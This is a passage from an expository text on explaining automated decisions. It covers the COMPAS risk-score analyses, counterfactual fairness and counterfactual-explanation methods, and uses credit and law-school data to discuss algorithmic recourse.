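Partial dependence can also rely on predictions for people who could not exist. Loomis had returned to custody from parole at least five times. A partial dependence curve for age would combine that record with every age in the data, including 18.

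Accumulated local effects, which Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed as a remedy, keep each person close to their real age. The software divides the ages into narrow intervals, such as 18 to 20 and 20 to 22. For the people in each interval, it changes their age from the bottom of the interval to the top and averages the changes in their scores. Adding up these averages from the youngest interval to the oldest gives the curve. The total change between 18 and 50 therefore combines effects on different people, and may not match the effect on any one person. The method also requires a factor with a natural order, which race does not have.

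### Local surrogates and quantitative input influence

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), estimates the effects of several factors at once. It generates altered copies of a person's record, obtains the model's output for each and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This formula is called a local surrogate, and its slope for each factor estimates that factor's effect on the output for records similar to that person's.

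The slope depends on how quickly the weights fall as copies differ more from the original record. For the invented lender's applicant, a surrogate that uses only the original record and the copies with one change gives the missed payment a slope of 0. If all eight possible records count equally, the slope is −50. If each change divides a copy's weight by four, it is −20. A defendant given one of these numbers would need to know how the software defined "near" to interpret it.

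Datta, Sen and Zick take another approach in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). They replace a person's value for one factor with random values from the population, keep the other factors fixed and measure how much a chosen quantity changes. The quantity can be one person's chance of approval or the gap between two groups' approval rates. Their example is a removals firm whose hiring decisions are correlated with both sex and the ability to lift heavy weights. Varying each factor separately shows which one the firm uses. The firm may have a legal defence only if it uses lifting ability.

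The method can also vary several factors together. If the lender's eight kinds of applicant are equally common, randomising the refused applicant's missed payment and high debt together removes both problems a quarter of the time, which raises the chance of approval from zero to 25 percent. Randomising either one alone would leave it at zero.

### ProPublica's analysis of race and age

Researchers outside Northpointe could not do any of this with COMPAS because they could not run it. They had only scores that it had already given to different people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published two months before the Loomis ruling, used scores from 2013 and 2014 obtained from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. The news organisation matched the scores to court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years.

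They then fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to estimate the chance of a medium or high score. It adjusted for sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, later reoffending and three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 77 percent more likely to get one for violent reoffending. Age had a bigger effect. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as those aged 25 to 45 to get a medium or high score for general reoffending.

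The 45 percent applies to a reference defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend. His chance of a higher score, calculated from ProPublica's coefficients, is about 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. If he has ten prior offences instead, the chances are 76 and 84 percent, a relative increase of only about 10 percent. The relative effect of race therefore depends on the defendant's other characteristics, even in this fairly simple regression.

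Women were 19 percent more likely than comparable men to get a higher general score, but the coefficients imply that they were only about half as likely to get a higher violence score. These results don't show which account of COMPAS in Loomis was right. Among people COMPAS rated high-risk, about 61 percent of men and 48 percent of women reoffended, which gives some support to the Wisconsin justices' view that ignoring sex would make the scores less accurate.

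### Why Rudin, Wang and Coker disagreed

Rudin and colleagues used mostly the same data but started from Northpointe's own description of COMPAS. The published formula for the violence score combines age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with education and work. It has no term for race or sex. In the formula, the score falls by the same amount with each additional year of age.

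To test this, the researchers plotted raw scores against age. The lowest score at each age should belong to someone with no criminal history or other problems that would raise it, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. That edge was curved, not straight as the formula implies. They estimated that ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the general score by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.21 for ageing from 50 to 60.

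The researchers subtracted this curve from everyone's score, then tried to predict the remainder, which age did not explain, from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race to a linear model reduced its typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

They attributed ProPublica's result largely to its broad age bands. The median age at assessment was 27 for African Americans and 33 for white people. Both ages fall in the 25-to-45 band, so the regression treats them the same, but on the researchers' curve a 27-year-old scores 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old with the same record. Because the younger group was disproportionately Black, an effect of age could appear in the regression as an effect of race.

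This is a good reason to distrust the 45 percent figure, but it does not rule out an effect of race. By a rough calculation, the small improvement from adding race is compatible with an average gap of about 0.2 points between two equally large groups. Four years of age makes the same difference to a young adult's score. The researchers also had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, so they could not test whether those were proxies for race. They acknowledged that nobody outside the company could verify their reconstruction.

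Northpointe's reply partly supported them on age. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) recounts that the company called its published formula "clearly informal" and said that the guide containing it was not meant to cover transformations of the variables. The company also said that every agency using COMPAS had full access to the scoring process, but defendants do not have that access.

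The researchers found surprisingly little sign that criminal history affected the scores, although the relationship was somewhat clearer when they counted arrests instead of charges. One man with 22 arrests had the lowest possible violence score, which may have been an error. The Wisconsin judge had treated Loomis's score as further evidence of what his record showed. But the score largely repeated that record if COMPAS mainly reflects criminal history, as Northpointe's guide indicates, and was weak support for a conclusion about his conduct if COMPAS mainly reflects age.

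### What changing only a person's race can show

If COMPAS has no input for race, changing a defendant's race cannot change the score. This test can detect direct use of race, and researchers now run a version of it on language models by swapping the names in a prompt. But a result of zero does not rule out discrimination through proxies, which occurred in the St George's admissions program even though it had no field for ethnicity.

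A tester who also changes the proxies has to decide which ones to change. Suppose the invented lender's applicant belongs to an ethnic group whose members often have short credit histories because banks used to turn them away. Changing only the ethnicity leaves the score at 560. If the applicant would have had a long credit history in another group, changing that too raises the score to 600. The effect of ethnicity could therefore be reported as either zero or 40 points.

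In her 2019 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the Yale legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the problem is the idea of changing race while keeping everything else the same. In her view, race consists partly of social meanings and relationships. The test strips these away, so it does not change race as people live it. If police patrol a Black neighbourhood more heavily, for example, holding a resident's arrests fixed treats those arrests as unrelated to his race. Deciding what to hold fixed therefore requires a view of what race is and which kinds of treatment are wrong.

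The simple test still has some value despite Kohler-Hausmann's objection. An employer who accepts an application but rejects it when only the name is changed plainly has something to explain. The objection has more force when a court takes a result of zero to mean that race played no part.

Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva (2017) offer a causal method in *Counterfactual Fairness* that lets other factors change with race. An analyst first draws a diagram of which factors influence which. The next steps are to infer the person's unobserved background characteristics, *U*, from their record, change the group *A* from *a* to *a′*, and recalculate everything that the diagram says *A* affects. A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for someone with record *x*,

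P(*Ŷ*₍A←a₎(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*₍A←a′₎(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible outcome *y* and every other group *a′*. In other words, changing the group must leave the distribution of predictions for that person the same.

In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one ethnic group, who are no more aggressive than other drivers. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group, even if its model doesn't include ethnicity. Adding ethnicity to the model can correct this, because the insurer can then distinguish the group's preference for red cars from aggressive driving. The Wisconsin justices made a similar argument when they said that accounting for sex served defendants as well as the courts.

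The method's weakness is that it relies on a diagram that data alone usually cannot confirm, and two plausible diagrams can give different answers about the same person. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that a diagram with an arrow from sex to another factor treats that factor as a consequence of sex, when it may be part of what being a man or a woman means in a given society. However, counterfactual fairness makes the assumptions explicit, so the two sides in a lawsuit can argue about them.

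### When the complaint is about a group

A disparate impact claim instead concerns harm to a group, whatever anyone intended. Until July 2026, the "effects test" in Regulation B allowed such claims against lenders. Suppose that 30 percent of one ethnic group and 60 percent of another have missed a payment or have high debts. The invented lender will approve 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. Changing an applicant's ethnicity alone would never change the score, so the disparity is visible only in the approval rates. The second group's rate is 57 percent of the first's, well below the four-fifths that US regulators have long used as a warning sign in hiring.

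Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that in jury selection, employment and housing, such statistics can be enough to make the decision-maker justify the outcome.

ProPublica's best-known finding was also a group statistic. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

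In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was biased, arguing that a given score was about equally predictive for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures fit this argument, since 63 percent of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, as did 59 percent of white ones. Across all scores, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white ones reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot be equally predictive and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

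Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. This inflated the reoffending rates but had little effect on the gap in error rates.

Rudin and colleagues found that a rule based only on age, predicting arrest for anyone aged 24 or under, also wrongly flagged African Americans more often, by about 10 percentage points. The error rates therefore can't show that COMPAS used race, although they do show who its mistakes harmed.

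Loomis could not have won on such figures alone. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a Black man's death sentence despite a study showing that death sentences in Georgia were much more common when the victim was white. The Court required him to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Criminal defendants therefore need evidence about individual decisions, which is hard to get from a secret model.

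### COMPAS and the law since 2016

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) reports that hundreds of places still use COMPAS and that its weights remain secret. The jail, in New Mexico, uses it to decide how securely to house inmates. The company, equivant, now also sells a newer version, which it describes in *Behind-the-Scenes*, so the Florida results may not apply to every current score.

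Wisconsin judges may not be following COMPAS scores closely. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024) found from state data that a person's COMPAS risk level may not correspond to the length of their sentence. This would be consistent with the limits set in Loomis, but it does not show what effect, if any, the score had in a particular case.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling stands but binds only Wisconsin courts. Other states have given defendants more access to their risk assessments. Also in 2017, the Kansas Court of Appeals held in *State v. Walls* that a defendant was entitled to see the details of a different risk assessment, which a judge had used to set his probation conditions. In 2019 Idaho barred developers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence in criminal cases. Defendants there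 can review all the data and calculations behind their own scores, which should let them work out how much a single wrong answer added to the score.

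## The 2017 proposal for counterfactual explanations, tested on law students' grades

Few people have the access that Idaho gives defendants, and most companies would rather not provide it. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain a decision while keeping the formula secret.

In the proposal's example, a lender turns down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000, which she can understand without knowing any statistics.

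Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their circumstances to get a better one. The income statement could help with any of these. An applicant who actually earns £50,000 would realise that the lender had the wrong figure. One who does earn £30,000 would know not to reapply after only a small pay rise.

They proposed that companies give counterfactual explanations on request after any automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human had taken part. This went well beyond the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in which they found no binding right to an explanation. But European courts have since ruled on what the regulation requires.

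### Searching for the closest possible world

The idea comes from philosophy. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis argued that "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q happens in the possible world most like ours in which S happens. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), Lewis admitted that the weak spot of his theory was its vague notion of similarity between worlds.

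To search for the closest world with the desired outcome, software needs a number for similarity, so Wachter and colleagues treated each possible world as an altered copy of the person's record and measured its distance from the original. Their search solves

min over *x′*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *x* is the person's record, *x′* the altered copy, *f* the model, *y′* the target output and *d* the distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises changing the person. The software finds the best *x′* for a modest weight λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the same software adjusts the data.

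The example of the invented lender shows what raising λ does. The refused applicant has all three problems and scores 560. The target is the cut-off of 650, and each problem removed counts as a distance of 1. The table gives the total penalty for four of the eight possible records, leaving out the four that never have the lowest total.

| Weight λ | No change (560) | Remove short history (600) | Remove missed payment and high debt (660) | Remove all three (700) |
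|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | **0.81** | 1.25 | 2.01 | 3.25 |
| 0.0003 | 2.43 | **1.75** | 2.03 | 3.75 |
| 0.001 | 8.10 | 3.50 | **2.10** | 5.50 |

At the lowest weight, the search changes nothing. At the middle weight, it removes the short history, which adds 40 points but does not get the loan. At the highest weight, it removes both the missed payment and the high debt, which is the unique smallest change that gets the loan approved. Neither the Shapley values nor the local effects showed that both had to be removed.

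With more factors, software cannot try every record, so it usually improves one record step by step and can get stuck. If it changed one factor at a time, it would remove this applicant's short history and reach 600, and then no other single change would help. Wachter and colleagues therefore started from several random points and kept the best result. Most later methods are also heuristics, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), so they may miss the closest counterfactual.

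### Measuring the distance

Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of search software made little difference, but the choice of distance mattered a great deal. They recommended

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor *k*, a measure of how much that factor usually varies. Suppose five borrowers earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median income is £30,000, and the borrowers' distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, zero, £10,000 and £170,000. The median of those distances is £10,000, so a rise from £30,000 to £45,000 has a cost of 1.5. The richest borrower could earn £2 million without affecting this.

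Dividing by the MAD puts income, age and exam marks on a comparable scale. Using absolute changes, instead of the squared changes used in many distance measures, keeps the number of changed factors small. With squares, one change of two units adds 4 to the distance, while two changes of one unit add only 2, so spreading the change over many factors gives a smaller distance. With absolute values, both options add 2, and the search tends to put all of the change into the factor that moves the output most per unit of distance.

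### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on records of American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). Fairness researchers often use these records because models trained on them show bias against Black students. The network has too many weights to explain to a student. The paper gives the number as 941, although a network with the two hidden layers of 20 neurons it describes would have 521.

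A predicted score of 0 meant an average first year. For each of five students, the method searched for the closest record that would score 0. Two of the students were above average, so their counterfactuals described how they could have done worse.

The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the first search treated it as a continuous variable and returned meaningless values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would still have allowed fractions, so the researchers ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. The table shows the counterfactuals after this fix for each of the three distances they tried.

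| Student's record and predicted score | Squared changes | Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute changes, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: white, GPA 3.1, LSAT 39.0 (0.17) | GPA 1.5, LSAT 38.4 | GPA 3.0, LSAT 34.0 | LSAT 34.0 |
| 2: white, GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0 (0.54) | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1 | LSAT 32.4 |
| 3: Black, GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0 (−0.77) | White, GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9 | White, GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4 | White, LSAT 33.5 |
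| 4: Black, GPA 2.4, LSAT 28.5 (−0.83) | White, GPA 4.8, LSAT 29.4 | White, GPA 2.6, LSAT 35.7 | White, LSAT 35.8 |
| 5: white, GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3 (−0.57) | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1 | LSAT 34.9 |

Measuring distance as the sum of squared changes produced counterfactuals with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. With this measure, a change of one grade point counts the same as a change of one exam mark, although grades vary much less than marks. Scaling each change by the variable's standard deviation made the grades believable but still changed them for every student, while the recommended distance left them unchanged.

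The software turned the last column into a sentence for each student. According to these sentences, students 1, 2 and 5 would have had an average predicted score if their LSAT scores had been 34.0, 32.4 and 34.9 respectively. Students 3 and 4 would have had an average predicted score if their LSAT scores had been 33.5 and 35.8 respectively and they had been "white".

The third author, Russell, later described problems with the method in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019). The MAD of a yes-or-no factor is always zero, so the recommended formula cannot be applied to race, and he used a scaled standard deviation for such factors instead. He also estimated that fixing every yes-or-no value in turn, as the 2017 paper did for race, would take about four million runs on a set of home-loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. His method builds the permitted values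 into the search, but it works only for linear models.

A second experiment in the 2017 paper used a similar network to predict the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight factors. The search was for records with a predicted risk of 0.5, using only values within the range of the training data. Two of the three published counterfactuals changed only the insulin level, and the third also changed the glucose level. Wachter and colleagues compared these statements to a doctor's warning about weight. However, the statements describe only the model's score. The method assumes nothing about what causes diabetes, so a woman could not conclude that lowering her insulin level would protect her.

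### What a change of race proves

The sentences for students 3 and 4 are evidence that the network used race. Every change adds to the distance, so the closest counterfactual should not include a change of race unless the result depends on race. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that this alone does not prove illegal discrimination, because the use of race may have a legal justification.

The same network scored the white students, but their sentences leave out race because the search counted changing the exam score as a smaller change. A counterfactual that changes race therefore shows that the decision depended on race, but the decision may also have depended on race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Similarly, a short history lowers the applicant's score by 40 points at the invented lender, but the counterfactual does not mention it.

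Russell returned to the same five students with a simpler model, a logistic regression, and generated several counterfactuals for each. These now showed that the model would have scored students 1 and 2 below average if they had been Black and nothing else had changed, even though student 2 had by far the best marks of the five. Only 6 percent of the students in the data were Black, so a change of race counted as a large change. Russell warned that if the bias had been slightly weaker, the 2017 method might never have revealed it to anyone.

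A regulator who collected one counterfactual from each customer could therefore clear a discriminatory lender by mistake. Wachter and colleagues said large-scale statistics were probably better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

### The link to adversarial examples

Engineers already used almost the same search to attack models. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a 3D-printed turtle that image software labels a rifle. Wachter and colleagues called this essentially a counterfactual by a different name. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues worked out conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021).

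This is awkward for anyone who wants to give customers the results as explanations. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that the two are formally equivalent but say they differ in the meaning of what changes. Unlike a change in a borrower's income, a change in a few hundred pixels means nothing to the person viewing the image.

Freiesleben thinks there is a formal difference too. An adversarial example has to make the model give a wrong answer, while a counterfactual need not. A counterfactual also has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. He imagines a bank whose form asks about pets. If an applicant would have got the loan with a higher salary and one fewer existing loan, that is an ordinary counterfactual. If she gets it by falsely claiming to own two pets, she has fooled the model with an adversarial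 example.

An honest search might also return the pets as an explanation. That explanation would be accurate but useless as advice, though it would give the bank very good evidence that something was wrong with its model.

### Who chooses among the counterfactuals?

In the example of the invented lender, only one smallest change would get the applicant approved, but a model with dozens of factors usually offers many routes to approval. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the counterfactuals that ten algorithms produced for one applicant in an Australian credit data set, which varied widely. A lender could therefore send the applicant the least embarrassing of several true explanations.

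Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that having several explanations is not necessarily a problem, which seems right if the applicant sees more than one. Wachter and colleagues had recommended giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, because the closest one may involve something they cannot change.

Russell produced such sets by forbidding each change once a counterfactual had used it, then searching again. In the FICO records, one applicant's first counterfactual changed an outside risk estimate from −9, the code for a missing record, to 72. This showed exactly what was missing from the file, although Huang and Grote doubted that counterfactuals were much use for finding errors. The later counterfactuals were less useful, and the last one in one list changed 13 factors at once.

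DiCE, a tool from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, finds the whole set together. It adds a reward for variety to the terms for reaching the target and staying close. For two counterfactuals at distance *D* from each other, the reward is proportional to

1 − 1/(1 + *D*)²

which is zero if they are identical, 0.75 if *D* is 1, and nearly 1 if they are far apart. DiCE also removes the penalty for overshooting, since an applicant who clears the cut-off comfortably has still succeeded.

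In tests on four data sets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the outcome, even in sets of ten, while simpler methods produced more duplicates and failures as the sets grew. However, DiCE's counterfactuals differed more from the original person. One test used a model that Mothilal and colleagues had trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data. For a Black woman with ten prior offences who the model predicted would reoffend, one counterfactual changed only her race to white. Another reduced her prior offences to nine and her charge from a felony to a misdemeanour.

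A varied set of counterfactuals gives applicants a choice, but the company still decides how many to show. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) predicts that firms worried about trade secrets, or about people gaming the system, will not let applicants explore freely. A rule that required several counterfactuals would probably have to specify how many.

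### Closest or most realistic

The closest record that changes a decision may describe a person who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues found that altered images often fall just outside the range of real ones, and concluded that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close. The problem occurs with credit records too. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) describes advice to pay 30 to 59 days late less often but 60 to 89 days late more often. In DiCE's results on US census data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person older.

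The usual remedy is to require the altered record to be plausible, meaning similar to real ones. Some methods use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary records. If it rebuilds a proposed counterfactual badly, the record is probably unusual, so the search rejects it. But very few methods prioritize plausibility, according to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025).

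Two papers from 2026 propose ways to make counterfactuals more realistic. The method in *P²CE* looks for plausible counterfactuals that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. It would not, for instance, suggest large investments for a young applicant, because few young people have them. *Counterfactual Training* instead trains the model itself to yield more realistic counterfactuals. This reduced one measure of implausibility by about 10 percent on three real data sets, including credit records, but had no significant effect on two others.

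Making a counterfactual more plausible usually moves it further from the original case. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people learned an abstract task better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists other qualities that compete with closeness, such as changing few factors and leaving unchangeable ones alone, and describes the choice of a method as a trade-off.

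The 2017 paper's three aims can help in choosing which counterfactual to give. Someone who plans to reapply needs a realistic target, and experiments are needed to test whether people can reach such targets. Someone who wants to contest the decision may be better off with an absurd counterfactual. For example, if a model would approve a borrower for paying later, filtering out implausible counterfactuals would hide the best argument against the model.

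### How much one counterfactual reveals about the model

An applicant with a counterfactual knows the model's output for two records, her own and the altered one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that she can safely conclude nothing else if the model may be arbitrarily complex and the counterfactual is just some nearby record with a different outcome. The model could give any output for every other record, and no finite number of such counterfactuals would help.

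If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest one, every nearer record must have the original outcome. For example, if the invented lender guarantees that removing both the missed payment and the high debt is the smallest change that works, the applicant can infer that no single change would have been enough. But practical searches for counterfactuals rarely provide this guarantee.

Mothilal and colleagues got more encouraging results using a simple program as a stand-in for a person who sees a few counterfactuals and guesses the outcomes for nearby records. On the census data, with four counterfactuals, the program's guesses scored 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.19 for LIME, the local surrogate method. However, the networks were small, and 0.44 is too low to rely on when deciding whether to reapply. These results are compatible with the proof, which concerns what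 an applicant can be certain of.

The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed are meant to supply the missing certainty. Their example, based on German credit data, tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant does not open a current account. The card adds that housing and other loans make no difference, but that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result. The model is a decision tree, whose rules make such limits easy to find. A lender using a large neural network would probably have to do much more work to give the same assurances.

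## Whether an applicant can act on the explanation: experiments on credit data

For the invented lender's applicant, the smallest change that would get the loan is removing both the missed payment and the high debt. The applicant can pay off the debts but has to wait for the missed payment to stop counting, which takes a year from when it was missed. An applicant who receives this correct counterfactual, clears the debts the next day and reapplies will still score 560.

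Waiting a year also lengthens the credit history, and if it no longer counts as short, the score will be 700 instead of 660. The exact wording of the rule matters even more. If the rule covered any missed payment, however old, four of the eight kinds of applicant could never get a loan. The lender could still send each of them an accurate list of reasons and an accurate counterfactual.

Since 2018, researchers have used public lending data to measure how often refused applicants have recourse and how often explanations point them to it. The experiments alter records on a computer and do not follow real borrowers, so they show only whether advice would work for someone who managed to carry it out.

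### Four assumptions behind the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that counterfactuals and American refusal notices both include only a few factors, and work as advice only if four assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that each factor corresponds to something a person can do. Someone who needs a higher income might change jobs, wait for a raise or work longer hours. If the lender also counts time in the current job, changing jobs resets that count, so the applicant may reach the suggested income and still be rejected. Someone who waits for a raise increases both income and time in the job, and may qualify with less income than the explanation stated.

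Lenders also have to assume that their own data show how hard each change is. The 2017 counterfactual method scales a change by how much that factor usually varies among borrowers. On one lender's data, $5,000 of extra income might count the same as another year in the job, while on a competitor's data it might take $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person.

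Another assumption is that applicants can treat the loan separately from the rest of their lives. Someone about to take a job with better health insurance is unlikely to turn it down for the sake of a credit application. If the lender hasn't mentioned length of employment, she may pay off her debts as advised but change jobs in the meantime, and be refused the loan because of a factor she didn't know about.

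Finally, the advice assumes a simple and stable model, but lenders retrain their models regularly. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five, so someone who overshoots the target loses the benefit. Interest rates also vary, and a borrower who learns how to qualify may not realise that the advice leads only to an expensive loan and that a cheaper one would require different changes.

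Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in dealing with these problems. Explanations are supposed to give applicants more control over their own affairs. But to choose useful advice, a lender must either guess what is good for a person, which is paternalistic, or collect information about their health, family and plans, which invades their privacy. People tell lawyers such things, but lawyers must act in their clients' interests and lenders have no similar duty. A lender could, for example, base its advice on the interest rate that earned it the most.

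Their minimum remedy is for lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to give advice in the applicant's best interests. Disclosure would be easy to require, but the duty would be harder to enforce against a company that profits from the interest its customers pay.

### Limiting the search to feasible actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with the first assumption by restricting the search. For a person with record *x*, they define a set *A*(*x*) of feasible actions and solve

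min cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

where *a* is the list of changes to the person's factors. Age cannot change, education can only increase, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The method covers linear models, which add up weighted factors. For these, standard optimisation software can find the cheapest action or prove that none exists. The 2017 search could not prove this, because a failed search might only have got stuck.

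The software can also list the easiest action for each combination of factors. The researchers call this list a flipset. In one example, a credit card customer whose most recent payment was zero could have got credit by paying $790, or by paying $515 and having a zero balance in two of the past six months instead of one.

They measured difficulty in percentiles. A difficulty of 20 means the person must move at least 20 percentiles on some factor, relative to other borrowers. On the records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained nine versions of a logistic regression that differed in how strongly the training discouraged using many factors. The versions were about equally accurate. Everyone had recourse under the versions that used many factors, but as the number of factors fell, some people were left with none and the median difficulty rose from 20 to 39 percentiles.

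The cause was a factor recording whether the customer had ever defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would restore recourse, much as the invented lender's one-year limit does. Simplifying a model therefore makes its decisions easier to explain but doesn't guarantee that people can act on them. A developer who compared models only on accuracy would not notice the difference.

A second experiment used 150,000 records from *Give Me Some Credit*, a public data competition. Lenders often have little data on young adults, so the researchers trained one model on all ages and another on data that excluded anyone under 35. They set both to approve 10 percent of applicants. The median young adult had to move 14 percentiles to qualify under the first model and 66 under the second.

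These costs are probably too low, because the experiment treated every factor except age and number of dependants as changeable. That included past late payments, but a borrower can only wait for those to drop off the record.

The third data set described 1,000 German borrowers. The model did not use sex, but the difficulty of getting a decision changed still differed between men and women with similar predicted risks. Some feasible actions were also of little use. One applicant who wanted to borrow $7,432 over 36 months could have qualified by borrowing $912 over seven months and getting a telephone.

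Getting a telephone is unlikely to make anyone better at repaying a loan. Ustun and colleagues warn that advice like this can harm an applicant who follows it, gets the loan and then defaults. They would prefer to recommend only actions that also improve the chance of repayment, but identifying those actions requires knowing what causes people to repay.

### Why advice has to follow causes

A feasible action can have further effects on other factors, which may help or hinder the applicant. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which a lender approves a loan if

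salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches $200,000. If nothing else changes, the applicant needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. A counterfactual would give one of these figures.

Now suppose that people save 30 percent of their salary, so that their balance is 0.3 × salary + *U*, where *U* stands for everything else about their finances. The effect of a raise takes three steps to work out:

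1. Infer *U* from the record: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. Once the extra savings have built up, a raise of $10,000 is enough. The counterfactual overstated the necessary raise by $15,000, which might have discouraged the applicant from trying. In the example where the new job resets length of employment, ignoring side effects makes the advice too optimistic instead.

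Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, taking its consequences into account. They prove that, if the causal equations are right, this action never takes more effort than carrying out the ordinary counterfactual. They also separate factors that a person can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. For instance, people can't directly raise their credit score, but it can rise after they save more.

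A test of the method on the German data used four factors: sex, age, loan amount and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary counterfactual was an age of 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the study's measure, this took 42 percent less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, ordinary advice required on average 39 percent more effort than causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree.

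These reductions depend on the causal equations, which the researchers estimated by fitting straight lines to the same data. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. But a lender who uses ordinary counterfactuals instead is still implicitly assuming that changing one factor has no effect on the others, which is almost certainly false for salary and savings.

### Advice that stops working when the model changes

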